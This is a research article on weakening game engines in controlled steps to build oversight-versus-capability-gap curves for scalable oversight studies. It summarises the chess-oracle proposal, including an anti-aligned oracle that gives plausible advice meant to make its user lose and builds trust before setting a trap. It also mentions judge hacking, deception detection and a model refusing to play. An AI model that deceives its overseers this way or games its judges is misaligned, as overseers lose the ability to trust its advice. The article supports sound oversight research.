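# Setting the strength of game engines to study oversight across a capability gap

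## Why an experimenter would want to set the capability gap

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. The supervisor may be a person who checks a model's work, or a smaller model that people have more reason to trust. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) described it as supervising systems that may outdo people on "most skills relevant to the task at hand". Researchers have proposed several protocols for this, and some have made progress in limited trials, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one in production.

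Researchers can use game engines, the programs that play chess or Go, to study part of the problem under controlled conditions, because an experimenter can weaken an engine in small steps. In such an experiment, the stronger engine is the advisor, which proposes moves or makes claims about a position. The overseer is the weaker party that judges those moves or claims, and may be a person, a weakened engine or a language model. The capability gap is how much stronger the advisor is than the overseer on some stated measure.

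Developers of AI systems want to know how oversight success changes as the capability gap grows. Human overseers stay about as capable as they are now while the systems improve, so a protocol that works at today's gap has to keep working at a larger one. A trial at a single gap cannot show whether it will. An overseer who defers to the advisor on hard questions will do well as long as the advisor is right, and the trial may never show how that overseer does against an advisor that is both stronger and wrong. A plot of oversight success against the gap, called an oversight-versus-gap curve, is more useful. To draw one, the experimenter has to vary the gap while holding everything else constant.

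Bowman and colleagues noted in 2022 that oversight across a capability gap was difficult to study because no AI system yet exceeded people broadly. They proposed using tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail, so that the specialists can check the outcome. But this design relies on the abilities participants already have, so it gives only one gap, or a few, and the experimenter can't adjust them.

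### The trouble with pairs of language models

The obvious way to get a range of gaps is to pair language models of different strengths. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) fitted oversight curves this way, using fourteen models from five makers. One model missed a game because it kept refusing to play, another missed a different game because the hosting service had stopped offering it, and the makers may have updated others during the two months of experiments. Anyone repeating the study now could choose stronger models, but would find it no easier to keep the hosted ones unchanged.

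A bigger problem is that two models differ in more than skill. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), models marked each other's answers to exam questions without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the small Qwen model was the weaker of the two on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which did have a key, getting 41% right to the Llama model's 51%. Across nine judges, models got higher marks when their mistakes were more similar to the judge's, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the partial correlations ran from 0.35 to 0.65). So an experimenter who replaces an advisor with a stronger one from another family changes both the capability gap and the advisor's similarity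 to the overseer, and both affect the overseer's marks.

Models also differ in what they are good at. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI looked for the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. One general dimension accounted for about half the variance, which is enough to make a single capability number useful for language models. A second dimension, only borderline significant, distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Two models at the same general level can therefore have different strengths and weaknesses, and an overseer may be unable to judge a given advisor in exactly the areas where that advisor is good.

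Using models from one family removes some of this, but allows very few steps in capability. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a test of how well judges detect deception by stronger agents, using only Qwen-2.5 models. The four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, gave sixteen pairs of judge and agent. The plain language-model judges got worse as the agents got larger, but four sizes give only a rough curve, and larger models in the same family have more knowledge as well as better reasoning.

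*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the capability gap from the effect of the overseer's own quality. Wang trained small models to win the approval of a judge model, and asked whether the speed and extent of the judge's failure depended on the gap between the two models or only on the judge. For any one trained model, improving the judge changes the gap by the same amount, so separating the two effects requires pairing several judges with several trained models. Wang had twelve pairs and could not formally separate them. Size was also a poor predictor of a judge's behavior. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families and facing the same trained model, settled between 0.37 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 (no more gullible than at the start) to 1 (accepts every wrong answer).

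Language models still belong in oversight experiments because they are the systems people will have to oversee. But these problems are a reason to add a second kind of experiment, in which the experimenter sets the capability gap.

### What an engine does

A chess engine has two parts, an evaluation and a search. The evaluation takes a single position and returns a number for how good it is for White. Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins the engine championships, uses a neural network for this. The search, called minimax, tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on down to some limit. It evaluates the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming White always chooses the branch with the highest number and Black the branch with the lowest. The engine then starts again one half-move deeper. Its depth is the number of half-moves it nominally looks ahead, so it needs depth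 9 to see a forced mate in five moves.

A complete search cannot go very deep. The starting position has 20 legal moves and most later positions have more, so the Stockfish developers estimate that even a program searching millions of positions a second would only reach depth 8 or perhaps 10. Real engines therefore drop moves that look bad, examine doubtful ones only shallowly, and follow forcing moves such as checks further than the rest. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered on average only about 1.5 moves at each half-move, which gives 1.5^50, or roughly 640 million positions. A search that kept all of 30 legal moves would reach about as many by depth 6. The depth an engine reports is therefore only a loose description of what it has examined, and the engine can miss a short mate that a plain minimax search would have found.

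An experimenter can stop an engine's search at any point, and the engine will play the best move it has found so far. The Stockfish developers' main advice to people who want the strongest move is to let the engine analyse for long enough. An experimenter who wants a weaker move can instead cap the number of positions (nodes) the engine visits before each move. Two copies of the same engine with different caps can then serve as overseer and advisor, with the same code, training and method of evaluating positions. The experimenter can choose from many possible caps, and a program on their own disk will not change or disappear halfway through the study. A cap may change more than the engine's strength, though, and other ways of weakening an engine clearly do.

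In chess, an experimenter can also use a full-strength engine to check who was right when the overseer and advisor disagree about a move. The engine is usually reliable enough to settle the question, and for endings with few pieces there are complete tables of perfect play.

### The Elo formula, and how far engines are above people

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the expected score is the average per game. For a player rated D points below the opponent,

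expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At D = 0 this gives 0.5. At D = 200, 10^0.5 is about 3.16 and the expected score is 0.24. At D = 400 it is 1/11, or 0.09. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so at D = 800 the weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess, but people now use the formula far outside chess. The fourteen language models of Engels and colleagues had ratings from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. That 274-point gap is not enormous, since it gives the weakest model an expected score of 0.17 against the strongest.

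An experimenter can also use the formula to estimate the gap from a match result. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* records a match between a grandmaster and an early version of Leela, an open-source engine, running on a consumer graphics card. Tang won one game, drew six and lost the rest, scoring 4 points out of 44, or 1/11. The best estimate of the gap is therefore 400 rating points, but with so few games, the range within one standard error is about 340 to 485.

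Matches on level terms are no longer informative, and the Leela developers now handicap their engine by removing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event played at such odds, where the engine won 18 games and the humans five. Leela kept the board so complicated that the players overlooked things masters can usually find with enough time, and they seldom lost through obvious blunders. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the developers offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 who could win more games than they lost over 30 games against a version that gives up its queen for a knight. The Spectator Australia reported on games in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the two players just behind Magnus Carlsen in the world rankings, played with an extra knight.

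Subtracting published ratings is not a reliable way to measure the gap between the best human and a top engine. Game results only fix differences between players who have met, directly or through common opponents. Each list therefore needs a player with an agreed rating as an anchor, and lists with different anchors do not share a scale. Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2804 in December 2026 according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). For Stockfish 18, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives 4093 on a list for chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on the list for another variant, while the Computer Chess Index (2026) gives 3553, 3627 or 3665 depending on the time allowed. Subtraction would put the engine anywhere from about 750 to almost 1,300 points above Carlsen. The Stockfish developers call a rating on the human scale "almost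 impossible", since a human would have to play the engine long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins, and a score of zero corresponds to an infinite gap in the rating formula.

Game engines are useful for oversight experiments because the experimenter can make the advisor anything from weaker than a human overseer to far stronger than any human who has ever played.

### The chess-oracle proposal

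Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and Armstrong (2021) proposed using chess in this way in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, a first version of which appeared in October 2020. An oracle is an AI system that can influence the world only by exchanging messages with people. They imagined a chess player who receives advice from a single oracle, much stronger than the player or the opponent. The oracle is either friendly, built to help the player win, or "anti-aligned", built to make the player lose by giving advice that looks reasonable. The player knows only the odds of each, which are bad enough that always ignoring the oracle beats always obeying it. They asked whether the player has a better policy than ignoring the oracle, and also "What happens if the skill gap between you and the oracle increases?"

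Miller and colleagues modelled their design on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The advisee, the opponent and the two kinds of oracle would be four AI players trained together, with the oracles stronger because they have more computing power. The advisee and the opponent should be equally strong without help, so that any benefit from the advice shows up in the results. Using two copies of one program would not ensure this, because training alongside the oracles would probably change how the advisee plays chess. Miller and colleagues therefore suggested testing the two without oracles and adjusting how much compute each has until they are equal. This is the basic technique of setting strength through compute, used here to close a gap.

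To test whether the advisee is listening, they would have it commit to a move before hearing the advice, then allow it only to keep that move or switch to one the oracle had proposed. They also suggested finding how low the probability of a friendly oracle must be before the advisee stops listening altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%. Measuring this threshold at a series of capability gaps would give a curve of oversight against gap. They foresaw that a player in a nearly lost position will follow anyone's advice, having little left to lose, so the experimenter also has to track the advisee's winning chances.

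A small game in the same paper shows that the stakes matter as well as the capability gap. A player opens two doors and hears an oracle's suggestion before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the great prize at once. A hostile one never would, because no trust it gained could make up for giving the prize away, so the player can tell which oracle is speaking once the first door is open. Suppose another door hides a trap that costs the player much more than the great prize is worth, but only if that door is opened second. The hostile oracle can then gain by giving the prize away first to win the player's trust, so good advice on the first door no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. The oracle's advantage in knowledge is the same in both versions. A curve measured with one set of stakes may therefore be a poor guide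 to results with another, and an experimenter who varies the gap should keep the stakes fixed.

Miller and colleagues presented no experiments but hoped someone else would build the oracles. They wanted versions that varied in relative strength, message length and probability of being friendly, in several games, to see whether any lesson held across them. They also worried that developers who had outwitted a chess oracle might think themselves ready for a powerful general AI. A forum proposal has since described a simpler version without deception, in which one player takes advice from a series of engines, each stronger than the last.

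### Two questions

To carry out such a plan, an experimenter has to work out which engine settings to use, how large a gap each produces, and what counts as successful oversight at each point on the curve. The experimenter also has to decide whether Elo is the right horizontal axis. Elo's units mean something, but as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* puts it, the meaning "doesn't translate outside of beating others", and an overseer is not trying to beat the advisor. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish astonished the chess world, but 72 games were draws, so the result amounts to a gap of only about 100 points. Two beginners 400 points apart have the same expected scores as two engines 400 points apart, but the Elo formula doesn't imply that the weaker beginner and the weaker engine would be equally good at telling when the stronger one is wrong.

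## The ways to weaken an engine and what each one changes

An experimenter usually controls a chess engine with a script that sends it text commands in a format called UCI (Universal Chess Interface), which Stockfish and many other engines accept. The script sends a position and a command to start searching, and the engine returns a move. Most handicaps add one line to this script. Some handicaps reduce the amount of searching, some replace the network that evaluates positions, and others change which move the engine picks after the search. The difference matters for oversight because an engine that never found the better move is a different kind of overseer from one that found it and played something else.

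### Node limits

The command "go nodes 1000" makes Stockfish stop searching after about 1,000 positions, or nodes. In a sample run from the opening position in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the engine completes depth 1 after 20 nodes and depth 6 after 752, then stops partway through depth 7 at 1,003. The cap can be any whole number, so this is the most finely adjustable handicap. Successive caps should differ by a ratio rather than a fixed amount, since going from 1,000 nodes to 2,000 has a far larger effect than going from 101,000 to 102,000.

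The evaluation network stays the same at every cap, so a capped engine should still evaluate quiet positions well. It should make mistakes mainly where the reason for or against a move lies deeper than it searched or on a branch it dropped.

With one processor thread and an empty hash table, the same build will give the same move for the same position and cap every time. The hash table stores results from earlier searches, which the engine can reuse without using up nodes. An overseer that judges a hundred unrelated positions should start each one with the command "ucinewgame", which clears the table. The table's size also affects strength. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, shrinking it from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered strength by about 95 Elo points. Size matters less at small caps, since a sample search of 45,000 nodes filled only about 2% of the default 16-megabyte table.

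A fixed cap unnaturally makes the engine spend the same effort on an obvious recapture as on the critical move of the game. Stockfish's "nodestime" option avoids this by giving the engine a clock that counts nodes. With five minutes for the game, three seconds added per move and a rate of 600 nodes per millisecond, the engine gets (300,000 + 3,000) × 600 = 181.8 million nodes for the whole game and divides them among its moves as it would divide time.

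Node limits aren't comparable across engines. A thousand nodes is a different handicap for Stockfish than for Leela, because Stockfish evaluates each position with a small, fast network, while Leela uses a much larger one and visits far fewer positions.

### Time limits

An experimenter can also limit the engine's time, either to a number of milliseconds per move or with a normal chess clock. A time limit can be set as finely as a node limit, but the number of positions the engine searches in that time depends on the machine. In two sample runs in the Stockfish documentation, the engine completed depth 10 after 20,978 nodes, but this took 100 milliseconds in one run and 70 in the other. It completed depth 11 after 132 and 98 milliseconds, so a limit of 100 milliseconds would have stopped the first run at depth 10 and allowed the second to finish depth 11.

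An engine's speed can also change on a single machine. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the operating system sometimes runs the engine on a processor's slower cores, and that a build compiled for the wrong type of processor can be much slower. The overseer and advisor may also slow each other down if they search at the same time on a busy computer. An experimenter who uses time limits should at least record how many nodes each engine searches per move.

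Time limits are mainly useful for matching published ratings. CCRL (2026), a project that ranks engines by playing them against each other, defines the time control of its Blitz list as the equivalent of two minutes plus one second per move on an Intel i7-4770K processor. Anyone using those ratings has to adjust the time limit for their own hardware.

### Depth limits

A depth limit stops the search after a set number of passes, so it takes only whole-number values, and the steps between them are uneven. In one of the Stockfish sample runs, the node count rose by about 20% from depth 4 to depth 5 (144 to 174) and more than sevenfold from depth 5 to depth 6 (174 to 1,303).

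The same depth also means different amounts of work in different builds. Another sample run from the same opening position, evidently with another version of the engine, searched 609 nodes to reach depth 5 and only 752 to reach depth 6. The first build searched less than a third as many nodes as the second at depth 5, but 1.7 times as many at depth 6, because each version has its own pruning rules. A description of an overseer as "Stockfish at depth 6" is therefore inadequate without the version.

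The number of nodes needed to reach a given depth also depends on the position. In a sample position where one king was about to be mated and had hardly any legal moves, a depth 5 search took 14 nodes. A depth-limited engine searches far fewer nodes in such positions than in a crowded middlegame, whereas a node-limited engine searches until it reaches its node limit.

Depth limits also have a floor, because the engine must search at least one pass. Stockfish's weakest built-in setting chooses its move at depth 1, with random errors added, and has a nominal rating of 1320. An engine limited to depth 1 without those errors is presumably somewhat stronger, so limiting depth alone will not produce a beginner.

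### Older and smaller networks

The handicaps so far don't change how the engine evaluates a position. The experimenter can weaken the evaluation by loading a different network, which in Stockfish means naming another file in the "EvalFile" option. The network has to be compatible with the build, so using one from several years ago generally means running the old release, which changes the search as well as the evaluation.

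Leela offers a cleaner series of strengths because its developers saved networks throughout training. The same program runs all of them, and they range from early networks that play almost at random to late ones that are extremely strong. However, an experimenter can choose only among the saved networks, and the gaps in strength between them depend on how training went.

An engine with a poor network misjudges positions. It may give too much weight to an extra pawn or too little to an exposed king, and it repeats the same error at the end of every line it examines. Searching further helps when the extra moves lead to positions the network evaluates accurately. Otherwise the engine examines more positions and still reaches the wrong conclusion. This makes an engine with a weak network an interesting overseer, because giving it more time to check the advisor's move may not help much.

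### Skill Level and UCI_Elo

Stockfish has two settings made for playing below full strength. "Skill Level" runs from 0 to 20, and 20 means no handicap. "UCI_Elo" accepts a target rating from 1320 to 3190 and takes effect when "UCI_LimitStrength" is on. The engine converts the target rating into a skill level, so both settings use the same mechanism. If an experimenter sets both, UCI_Elo takes precedence.

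At any level below 20 the engine does the following.

1. It searches for at least four candidate moves instead of one, and gives each a score.
2. When it completes depth 1 + level, ignoring any fraction in the level, it adds a bonus to the candidates' scores. Level 0 makes the choice at depth 1 and level 10 at depth 11.
3. It selects the candidate with the highest total, and plays that move when the search ends.

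amchess, in *Stockfish randomicity*, quotes the code for the bonus, which a comment in the program calls "our magic formula". Let gap be the distance between a candidate's score and the best candidate's score. Let spread be the distance between the best and worst candidates, with a maximum of one pawn. Then

bonus = (w × gap + spread × r) / 128,

where r is a random whole number from 0 to just below w, drawn separately for each candidate. The weakness w is 120 − 2 × level, according to *rshogi-core 0.1.4*, a library for Japanese chess whose developer copied this part of Stockfish.

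The first term removes most of a weaker move's deficit. At level 0, w is 120, so only 8/128, or a sixteenth, of the deficit remains. Even at level 19, only 36% remains. The second term adds a random amount of up to nearly a pawn, which can lift the weaker move above the best one.

The size of the resulting mistakes depends on how quickly the candidate moves get worse. If ten moves are about equally good, an engine searching the standard four candidates never plays the fifth best, and the handicap has almost no effect. If only one move recaptures a lost queen, the other three candidates are terrible and the engine may well choose one of them. At level 0, the formula can randomly select a move nearly 15 pawns worse than the best. Human beginners also make mistakes in quiet positions, where this engine can hardly make any.

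#### From Elo to level

The conversion from a target rating to a level, again as *rshogi-core 0.1.4* reproduces it, is

e = (Elo − 1320) / 1870

level = ((37.2473e − 40.8525)e + 22.2943)e − 0.311438,

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 19 lowered to 19.

For a target of 2255, the middle of the range, e = 935/1870 = 0.5. The inner bracket is 18.62 − 40.85 = −22.23. Halving that and adding 22.29 gives 11.18, and halving again and subtracting 0.31 gives a level of about 5.3. The engine therefore chooses its move at depth 6, with w at about 109.

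Suppose the best move at that point is half a pawn better than the second best, and the fourth candidate is at least a full pawn behind. The second move's deficit shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.07 of a pawn, and a random amount between 0 and 0.84 of a pawn is added to each move's score. If these were the only two moves, the engine would choose the worse one about 42% of the time.

The curve from target to level is far from straight. Evenly spaced targets of 1320, 1788, 2255, 2723 and 3190 give levels of 0, 3.3, 5.3, 9.1 and 18.4. One level spans about 235 points in the second quarter of the range, but only about 50 in the last quarter. Every target from 1320 to 1346 gives level 0, so those settings are identical.

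UCI_Elo is also probably less continuous than it looks. Targets from 2197 to 2382 all give levels between 5 and 6, so the engine chooses its move at depth 6 for all of them, and w falls only from 110 to 108. At 2383 the choice moves to depth 7, so most of the gain in strength should come in jumps. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (2019) includes a developer's note from July 2019 that reports a jump of about 143 Elo points between levels 10 and 11. The developers smoothed it by rounding fractional levels up or down at random, which put levels 10.25, 10.5 and 10.75 at 24, 68 and 99 points above level 10. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20211031-2143* (2021) records a later simplification that removed one of two randomizations in UCI_Elo, and the present rule drops the fraction when it sets the depth. An experimenter who wants gaps of 50 points should measure the actual gaps between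 settings, or use node limits.

#### What the rating refers to

According to the Stockfish documentation, the developers calibrated UCI_Elo at 120 seconds plus one second per move and anchored it to CCRL's 40/4 list. CCRL now uses the same 120+1 time control for its Blitz list. The ratings come from games between engines, so an engine set to 1500 won't necessarily be an even match for a person rated 1500. The lower limit of 1320 is just the engine's strength at level 0, as a reply in *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?* explains about an earlier version.

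The first calibration, in July 2019, used shorter games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) gives the results for 17 settings from 1375 to 2837. Every measured rating was within 45 points of its target, although two fell slightly outside the stated error. Joost VandeVondele, who wrote the code, warned that this was mostly a check of internal consistency. The two outside engines in the tournament finished about 200 points apart, but CCRL rated them 300 apart. The rating gaps between settings may therefore be too large or too small, even if the settings are in the right order.

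A setting with the same name can produce different strengths in different programs, or in different versions of one program. In the forum thread *UCI_Elo 1500 engines and FIDE Elo*, a tester set a number of engines to 1500 and rated them in a tournament. Stockfish 13 came out at 1539, and two versions of Deuterium came out at 1599 and 1171. In *Stockfish 13 crushed and other 1500 elo engines* (2021), Marcel Vanthoor found that Stockfish 11 and later were much stronger than Stockfish 10 at the same skill level.

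UCI_Elo also stops well short of full strength. Its highest target is 3190, while CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026 rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on eight processors. Part of this gap of about 600 points arises because a handicapped engine always searches at least four candidate moves. In Stockfish's own tests, searching four lines instead of one in the same time lowered its strength by about 199 points. Node limits can cover the range between 3190 and full strength.

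#### Traps for the experimenter

More thinking time barely strengthens Stockfish at a low skill level, because it selects its move early in the search. At level 5 it selects a move at depth 6, within milliseconds, and further search can't change that move, though the deeper results stay in the hash table and may help on the next move. At level 19 it selects at depth 20, and a short time limit may end the search before then, so that the engine has to choose from the candidates it has at that point. Hardware therefore affects play at high levels but has little effect at low ones.

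The handicap also applies only to the choice of move. The scores that Stockfish reports during its search contain no bonus, so if the overseer is Stockfish at level 3 and the script compares the reported scores of two moves, the handicap does not affect the judgement. An experimenter who wants a weak judge of moves, rather than a weak player, has to limit the search or the network, or add noise to the scores.

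Until 10 July 2026, Stockfish could crash or return an illegal move when it used endgame tables while playing below full strength. The tables reordered the candidate moves, so the spread in the bonus formula could become negative and overflow. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) includes the fix. With an older build, only the reference engine should use the tables.

### Searching less and choosing at random

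Two overseers can each play a losing move, for different reasons, where the advisor proposes a winning one. The first is capped at 1,000 nodes, and its search stops before reaching the refutation of its own move. The second has a low skill level, and its search scores the winning move highest before the bonus promotes another.

If the script asks both engines for a move again, the node-limited engine repeats its mistake because its calculation hasn't changed, but the engine with the random bonus may well choose differently. The bonus shrinks the best move's lead but doesn't reverse it, so over many draws the move with the highest score tends to be chosen most often. In the worked case above, which has only two moves, a majority vote over a few hundred draws would nearly always pick the better one. A team that lets its overseer reconsider, or takes a vote among several copies, would therefore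 see a large improvement with the random bonus and none with the node limit.

The two overseers would also respond differently to a refutation from the advisor. If the advisor shows the winning sequence of moves, the node-limited overseer can play through it and search from the final position, which gives it new information. The overseer weakened by a random bonus may already have seen the sequence, and the bonus still affects which move it chooses.

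The first case is closer to the usual worry about supervising stronger systems, that the supervisor can't see why an answer is wrong. Added noise may be a fair model of carelessness, which is also a real problem in human oversight, but a second look can fix careless mistakes.

Skill Level both limits the search and adds noise to the choice of move. At level 5 the engine chooses after searching to depth 6, so it misses deep tactics, and it also discards some of the good moves it finds. Raising the level deepens the search and reduces the noise at the same time, so an experimenter who finds that oversight fails below level 5 can't tell whether search depth or noise was responsible. To separate them, the experimenter could vary the noise while holding the number of nodes fixed, then vary the number of nodes while holding the noise fixed.

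### Engines that imitate people

An overseer meant to stand in for a person should make the mistakes that people make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether weakened engines make those mistakes. They took Lichess games between players of similar rating and sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions in each. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and rushed moves at the end. Then they counted how often an engine chose the move the person had played.

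Stockfish, at depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version matched players rated 1900 best, even the version at depth 1. The shallow versions should have matched weak players best if a depth limit made the engine play like a weak person. The versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 also had nearly identical results despite differing considerably in strength. Leela's saved networks matched from about 26% of the moves for an early network to 46% for the strongest, but each matched players of all ratings about equally well. The figures might be different now because these engines are old, and Stockfish still used evaluation rules written by people. The results are still a good reason to test a depth-limited engine before calling it a model of a weak player.

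The team then trained nine networks of its own, called Maia, to predict the next human move. Each was trained on 12 million human games from a single rating band. Their peak accuracies were between about 51% and 53%, and each network was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia does no search, and adding a little lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. It also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, which is probably the most useful property for an overseer.

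In the same study, Stockfish at depth 1 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in 45% of positions, and depth 11 agreed with depth 15 in 69%. The Maia networks for ratings of 1100 and 1900 agreed in 65%. Positions where the overseer and advisor disagree are the most informative for an oversight experiment, so the choice of handicap affects how many positions the experimenter has to collect.

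Later versions of Maia cover more levels with fewer networks. Maia-2 (2024) is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, so a user can change the level by changing a number. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes Maia-3 (2026) as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. For Go, the makers of the KataGo engine built a similar network that imitates players of a chosen strength and era. Allie, another chess model, adds search to a network trained on human games and searches longer where it predicts that a person would think longer.

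Maia-3 gets less reliable among the very best players. Carlson trained a small additional network to correct its predictions, using Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and Stockfish's scores for them as inputs. The engine scores hardly helped between 2500 and 2800, but for verified human players above 3000 in Lichess blitz games, they raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was largest where Maia-3's first choice failed for a tactical reason and the player had avoided it. This suggests that imitation without search is adequate up to strong master level, but that players above that calculate things the network doesn't. Data at the top is also poor, since engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least three quarters of Carlson's raw data above 3000.

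Imitation can also miss rare blunders at lower levels. In its standard form, Maia plays the most likely move, so it never makes a blunder that only one player in twenty would make in that position. To reproduce a real player's occasional lapses, the experimenter has to add randomness again, by drawing moves in proportion to the network's probabilities.

### What a low skill setting leaves in place

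Maia-2 uses the same weights at every level, so its 1100 setting may be a weak player or a stronger one with its knowledge switched off. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by looking inside the network on about 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but plays the best move from some higher setting upward. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

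The researchers first tested whether the low settings still represent the basic facts of the position. They listed 172 facts that a program can check from the board alone, such as whether a given square holds a piece with more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight is forking two pieces. For each fact and each of the 11 rating settings, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from the network's internal state. The probes' accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the setting (the standard deviation across settings averaged 0.57 percentage points). Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

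Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The part that first processes the board receives no rating, and the rating only affects how later layers combine that part's output. Information about attackers and defenders could easily be preserved when the rating changes. Because this information concerns only the current position, the test doesn't measure whether the model looks ahead less at low settings.

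In the second, more informative test, the researchers froze everything except the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They retrained that layer separately for each of 71 facts, using positions where the best move deals with that fact and the move chosen at the lowest setting doesn't. On new positions of the same kind, the share of best moves at settings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In the highest band reported, 1800 to 1999, it rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%. At settings where the original network still got the position wrong, blunders fell from 52.5% of moves to 8.0%.

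Jiao and colleagues tested whether the retrained layer had improved at chess in general or had learned to decode something peculiar to the low settings. A layer trained for one fact did worse than the original network on positions about other facts in every band but the lowest, so it had not improved in general. A layer trained only on internal states from the highest setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training with low-setting states. In a separate experiment, they left the final layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant fact. This raised the score in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

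So the information needed for the better move was present at the low setting in these positions. But the experimenters chose the right retrained layer for each position, which is a hint, much like telling a player to look at their knight. No single layer recovered the stronger play everywhere, and the network could already solve these positions at a higher setting. The 82.8% is therefore not an estimate of how well the 1100 setting could play whole games.

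The result means that Maia-2 at 1100 is a reasonable source of weak, human-like moves for an oversight experiment, but a doubtful model of a person who lacks the knowledge to play better. The problem is greatest if the experimenter trains the overseer, for instance to judge the advisor's claims, because a little training on the last layer may restore strength that the setting was supposed to remove. The original Maia networks are less prone to this problem because each was trained on one rating band, so the 1100 network never had to learn how 1900 players move. But Jiao and colleagues studied only Maia-2, and a network trained on weak games may also contain knowledge it doesn't use when choosing moves.

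### The handicaps side by side

An experimenter can combine limits on nodes, time and depth, in which case the search ends at whichever it reaches first.

| Handicap | How finely it varies | Typical mistakes | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node limit | Any whole number | Misses what lies beyond the search | Counts differ in meaning between engines; stored results can leak in |
| Time limit | Milliseconds | Same as a node limit | Strength changes with hardware and load |
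| Depth limit | Whole steps of very uneven size | Misses what lies beyond the search | Not comparable between versions or positions |
| Older or smaller network | Only the networks available | Misjudges positions, even after a long search | An old release also brings an old search |
| Skill Level, UCI_Elo | Levels 0–20, or 1320–3190 in probable jumps | Misses deep tactics and discards good moves it found | Reported scores stay unweakened; the rating scale comes from engine games |
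| Human-imitating network | Rating bands, or a rating as input | Common human errors | May retain unused knowledge; leaves out rare blunders unless moves are sampled |

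## Measuring the gap that a setting produces

A cap of 1,000 nodes per move has no rating until an engine using it has played some games. To measure the capability gap between two settings, the experimenter plays a match between them and turns the Elo formula round. If the stronger setting scores a share s of the points, the estimated gap is

D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)).

A score of 64% corresponds to a gap of 100 Elo points, and 76% to a gap of 200. A score of 100% gives an infinite gap, and an advisor searching a million nodes would score 100% or close to it against an overseer searching 500. The usual solution is a ladder of settings, in which each setting plays opponents close enough in strength to win or draw some games against it.

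A rating program then fits one rating per setting to all the results at once, choosing the ratings that make those results most likely. The standard model, Bradley-Terry, gives player A an expected score of a / (a + b) against player B, where a is 10^(A's rating / 400) and b is 10^(B's rating / 400). This is the Elo formula in another form.

The results still determine only the differences between ratings, which is enough to measure the gap between overseer and advisor. To compare the overseer with a person, or with the overseer in another study, the experimenter puts the ladder on a familiar scale by including an anchor from an outside list and holding its rating fixed.

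### From node counts to ratings

Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, used more than 110,000 games to build such a ladder for Stockfish 13 on a single processor core, from 1 node per move up to 256 million. Meloni anchored the ladder to Fruit 2.2.1, an engine that the Swedish testing group SSDF rated 2830 about twenty years ago. SSDF had calibrated its scale with hundreds of games between computers and people. Meloni's computer was about six times as fast as the one used for that rating, so Fruit got correspondingly less time. Where Fruit was too strong or too weak to give a useful score, Meloni matched Stockfish against itself, for example at 5,000 nodes against 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000.

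Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 1,000 nodes per move to beat an average or good club player. With fewer than 100,000, which take a fraction of a second to search, it beat Fruit, an engine Meloni treated as equal to a top human. Above that, each doubling of the node count added less strength, until the curve was almost flat. The top of the curve is based on only a few hundred games at 256 million nodes per move, because those games are slow. At a million nodes a second, one game of 80 moves a side would take about 11 hours.

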